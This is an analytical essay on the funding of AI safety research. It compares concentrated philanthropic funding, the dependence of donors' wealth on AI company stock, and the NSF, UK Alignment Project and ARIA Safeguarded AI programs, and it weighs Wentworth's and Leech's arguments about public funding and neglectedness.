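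Small funders can still start work that a large one later funds. In August 2023, four of Manifund's grantmakers gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. It later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organization that in 2026 won Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million. This is a real case of someone other than the dominant donor deciding first. But Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* uses it to raise money, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

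As in Sah and Stiglitz's model, having more funders helps only if they sometimes disagree, but the people who run these funds know each other well. The head of the Tactical Opportunities Fund and a former Coefficient strategist both advise Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that also funds safety research. The former head of its safety program moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a safety laboratory, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its backers for 2025. These funders may have independently judged the laboratory to be good or relied on the same opinions.

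The greatest danger is that a subject the dominant donor avoids will have almost no other funders. Coefficient acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organizations, and asked other donors to support them. If those areas could get money only from the rest of the 2025 list, they were competing for $157 million instead of $566 million.

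Coefficient does at least change course quickly. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. No government program in the earlier cases moved nearly as fast. The drawback is that one misjudgment can do far more damage, because fewer people have a chance to catch it.

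### Fortunes made in AI

Much of the new money comes from AI companies or people who own shares in them. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. These pledges are for charity in general, and nobody yet knows how much will go to safety research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the field's next wave of funding depends on the listings. Coefficient is already helping its grantees grow so they can use such money well if it arrives.

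This would add donors without adding much financial independence, since their wealth would rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, also have a lot of money invested in AI. One commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

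The field has already lost a large donor this way. The FTX Future Fund, funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. That was more than 40% of what Open Philanthropy gave in that whole year. The exchange went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a financial interest in what the research finds. A study showing that a leading model is unsafe could reduce the wealth of the donor who paid for it. Some funders have taken precautions. Coefficient plans to give its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work affects. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

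### The NSF's program on safe systems

A government can share the cost of research with philanthropies and still decide which projects to fund. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Staff from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews but had no vote, and they could not take part in any proposal.

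US universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply to the NSF for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if they tested their methods on a working system. The NSF chose the subject and set unusually strict requirements. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, state the conditions in which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. The NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate, as well as research on defending systems against attackers.

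NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 first-round projects. Judging by its summaries, eight are about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods of controlling such systems. One is about recognizing data unlike a system's training data. Only two, led by Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, deal mainly with AI that generates text or other content. The call for proposals mentioned ways to inspect a model's internal logic, but none of the 11 summaries describes work on this.

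The grants went largely to people who already worked on related problems. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the researchers in the program came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly) or the study of computer-controlled machines. The organizers of the February 2025 workshop therefore also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. Participants discussed newer problems such as attacks on AI agents, which the original program had excluded.

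The NSF has since archived the program. Its newer work with DARPA on AI Forge gives more attention to interpretability, but the agency needed a new program to make that change. A researcher who won a four-year grant in 2023 may still be working under the old program's goals.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in summer 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, other funders had helped raise this to £27 million (about $36 million). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute.

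The institute set the problems but left the methods open. AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for work on either of two questions:

- How can developers stop an AI system from doing something dangerous, even if it tries?
- How can they design systems that don't try in the first place?

Researchers could ask for up to £1 million, and the project also offered computing time. The AI Security Institute explicitly welcomed people who had never worked on the subject. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, then outside experts and a separate board assessed the full proposals. The institute funded 60 projects in eight countries, on subjects that included mathematics, learning theory and economics. It accepted at most 7.5% of applications, and the average award was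 about £450,000.

The Alignment Project addresses the problems that companies have least reason to solve much more directly than the NSF program does, because both of the project's questions are about systems that might act against people's wishes. The 60 projects are too recent to judge by their results. The institute planned a second round for 2026.

Private funding has meanwhile grown. Coefficient granted $160 million to a single organization, Resolution, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire first round. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, now leads Resolution.

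### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency inspired by DARPA, announced a larger and narrower program in 2024, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who designed it, wanted AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general approach, which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. A specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's proposed actions will stay within those limits. If an AI helped run a power grid, for example, engineers would accept its plan only if the verifier confirmed that the chance of a blackout was low enough. The difficult part is building a world model that includes everything important, because a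 valid proof can still rest on a false assumption about the grid.

Here the funder chose the approach as well as the problem, as Japan's planners did with logic programming. This choice is easier to defend than theirs because AI companies have little reason to develop a safety method that might require a different kind of product, and because researchers can compete to build each part. But if nobody can write a good enough world model for open-ended tasks, most of the £59 million will have helped only with narrow uses such as power grids.

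ARIA has since funded a somewhat wider range of work. It joined the Alignment Project's coalition in 2025. In 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems that interact with each other.

### What pooling gains and loses

Pooled funds let a donor with money but no specialists rely on an experienced public body, and applicants write one proposal instead of five. They also reduce the number of independent decisions. In the earlier example, a good but unfamiliar project had a 92% chance of approval from at least one of five separate funders. If those funders pooled their money and held a single review, the chance would fall to 40%.

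This loss matters less if the donors would not have funded the subject on their own. OpenAI's £5.6 million probably did more for independent research in a public pool than it would have done inside the company, and researchers who dislike taking money directly from an AI company may accept it from a government. But a developer that provides a fifth of a fund's money could badly damage the fund by withdrawing. To avoid that, the fund's managers might turn down projects that would embarrass the developer, though there is no sign that the Alignment Project has done so.

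### The case for much more public money

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025), who works at a Berlin think tank, argued that governments should spend far more on alignment research. Fox estimated that worldwide spending on it, including by companies, was less than $400 million a year. Funding research also seemed politically easier than regulation, because it doesn't require governments to restrain their own AI industries.

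Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund that would receive 1% of government research spending from the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes. Those countries have a combined economy of about $60 trillion. If they spend around 3% of that on research ($1.8 trillion) and governments pay about a fifth of the total ($360 billion), the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year. Fox calculated that this would multiply world spending almost tenfold.

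That comparison is already out of date, because the donors on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Another $3.6 billion would roughly triple their spending. The two totals are not quite comparable, since Manifund's includes training and policy work, but the argument that almost nobody is paying for safety research is still much weaker than it was in March 2025. It is now a stronger argument that so much of the money depends on one couple and the value of AI companies.

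### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, responded to the idea of $100 billion a year for alignment by saying he would rather have no funding than public funding. He expected that a politician who knows nothing about the subject would hand out the money, and that researchers would describe whatever they already did as alignment. He thought such work would soon make up more than 90% of the field.

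Wentworth worries more about the effect on the field's standards than about the waste. The ordinary members of a field decide which work wins praise and, eventually, grants. If most of them do useless work, they will adopt standards that useless work can meet. New researchers will learn those standards, and good researchers will have trouble finding each other.

This could happen even if the number of good researchers grew. Suppose a field has 300 researchers, half of whom can recognize useful work, and a government expands it to 3,000, of whom only 10% can. The number who can recognize useful work has doubled from 150 to 300. But if a funder picks five reviewers at random, the chance that most of them can falls from 50% to less than 1%.

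Wentworth thinks cancer research has this problem too but still makes progress, because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no such test. Wentworth expected a huge fund to achieve less than a tenth of what its size would suggest, and thought it would probably do net harm because it would also speed up capability research.

Several people replied that these problems come from size and the difficulty of the subject, regardless of who funds the research. One wrote that private grantmakers also judge safety research mostly by superficial signs. Another pointed to France, where mathematicians have secure, publicly funded jobs and have won almost as many Fields Medals as those in the United States. This example is weaker than it looks, because other mathematicians can check a proof, but an alignment paper can contain a correct proof about a system that nobody will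 ever build.

Defenders of public funding also argued that interpretability gives researchers quicker feedback than alignment theory does. Wentworth agreed that interpretability work can be useful, but feared that the whole field would drift toward whatever is easy to test and neglect the most dangerous problems.

### What the grants say about the dispute

The NSF program supports part of Wentworth's objection, because researchers largely continued the kind of work they already knew. But most of them were not relabeling unrelated work, since making a robot or a power grid safe is safety research in the ordinary sense. Much of the outcome is explained by the NSF's rules, which asked for precise guarantees about a whole system. Control theorists know how to give such guarantees for a drone, but nobody yet knows how to give them for a chatbot.

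The Alignment Project is better evidence against the objection. The institute employs alignment researchers, defined two narrow problems and turned away more than nine in ten applicants, so public officials did not simply follow the majority view of a large field. Because the project invited newcomers, applicants could relabel other work as alignment research. A later check of what the 60 teams produced would be stronger evidence than any argument about incentives.

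Private funding has these problems too. If the count of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants is right, more than two-thirds of the recorded money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are among the easiest kinds of safety work to measure. Sudden expansion is also already happening without a state fund. Coefficient's broader safety spending will have grown about sixfold in two years if it reaches $1 billion in 2026.

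Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, not money. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused teams, or more than $23 million of grants per person. A new government fund would be looking for the same scarce people. The three public programs are all far smaller than the $100 billion Wentworth discussed, so they can't show what would happen at that scale. They do suggest that a fund of tens of millions can keep its standards if people who understand the subject write the call and choose the reviewers. A fund of billions would need to grow slowly enough to find many more such people.

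### How much ordinary academic research contributes

Gavin Leech, an AI researcher, has questioned whether safety is as neglected as its supporters say. Few people work specifically on the risks of advanced AI, but a great many academics study how to make AI reliable, understandable and hard to fool. Some of that work helps with today's safety problems, and some of those solutions will help with later ones. Even if each academic contributes much less than a specialist, their total contribution could be large. Leech also expected academic interest to grow.

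The result depends on how much one discounts the academics' work. Suppose there are 10,000 academics in related fields and 200 specialists. If an academic's work is worth 80% less than a specialist's, the academics contribute as much as 2,000 specialists would, ten times the contribution of the existing 200. If it is worth 98% less, the two groups contribute equally. If it is worth 99.5% less, the academics contribute only a quarter as much as the specialists. The headcounts are invented, but Leech's critics were arguing over discounts of roughly this size.

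One critic guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work that mattered, which implies a very steep discount on other researchers' work. The critic's main reason was that people are unlikely to solve the central problems unless they are deliberately trying to. A professor who studies rare errors in image classifiers might never ask whether a capable system could hide its intentions. Leech accepted that dedicated work is still necessary and agreed that headcount is a poor substitute for measuring what researchers achieve.

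The NSF's awards fit Leech's argument, since many capable academics are doing safety research that specialists in advanced AI would hardly consider part of their own field. The awards and ETO's broad count of safety articles are both evidence that "AI safety" as a whole is not especially neglected, but they are little help in judging whether particular problems within it, such as detecting deception, are neglected.

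This distinction matters to funders, according to a further reply to Leech. Some lines of safety research are substitutes, so leaving one unfunded does little harm if another succeeds, but others are useful only together. Suppose a safe system needs both reliable behavior in unfamiliar situations and goals that match its users' intentions, and researchers have independent chances of 80% and 10% of solving these problems in time. The chance of solving both is 8%. Raising the first chance to 90% would increase that to 9%, while raising the second to 20% would double it to 16%. A public fund that allocated money by how many academics already work on each problem would mostly fund the first.
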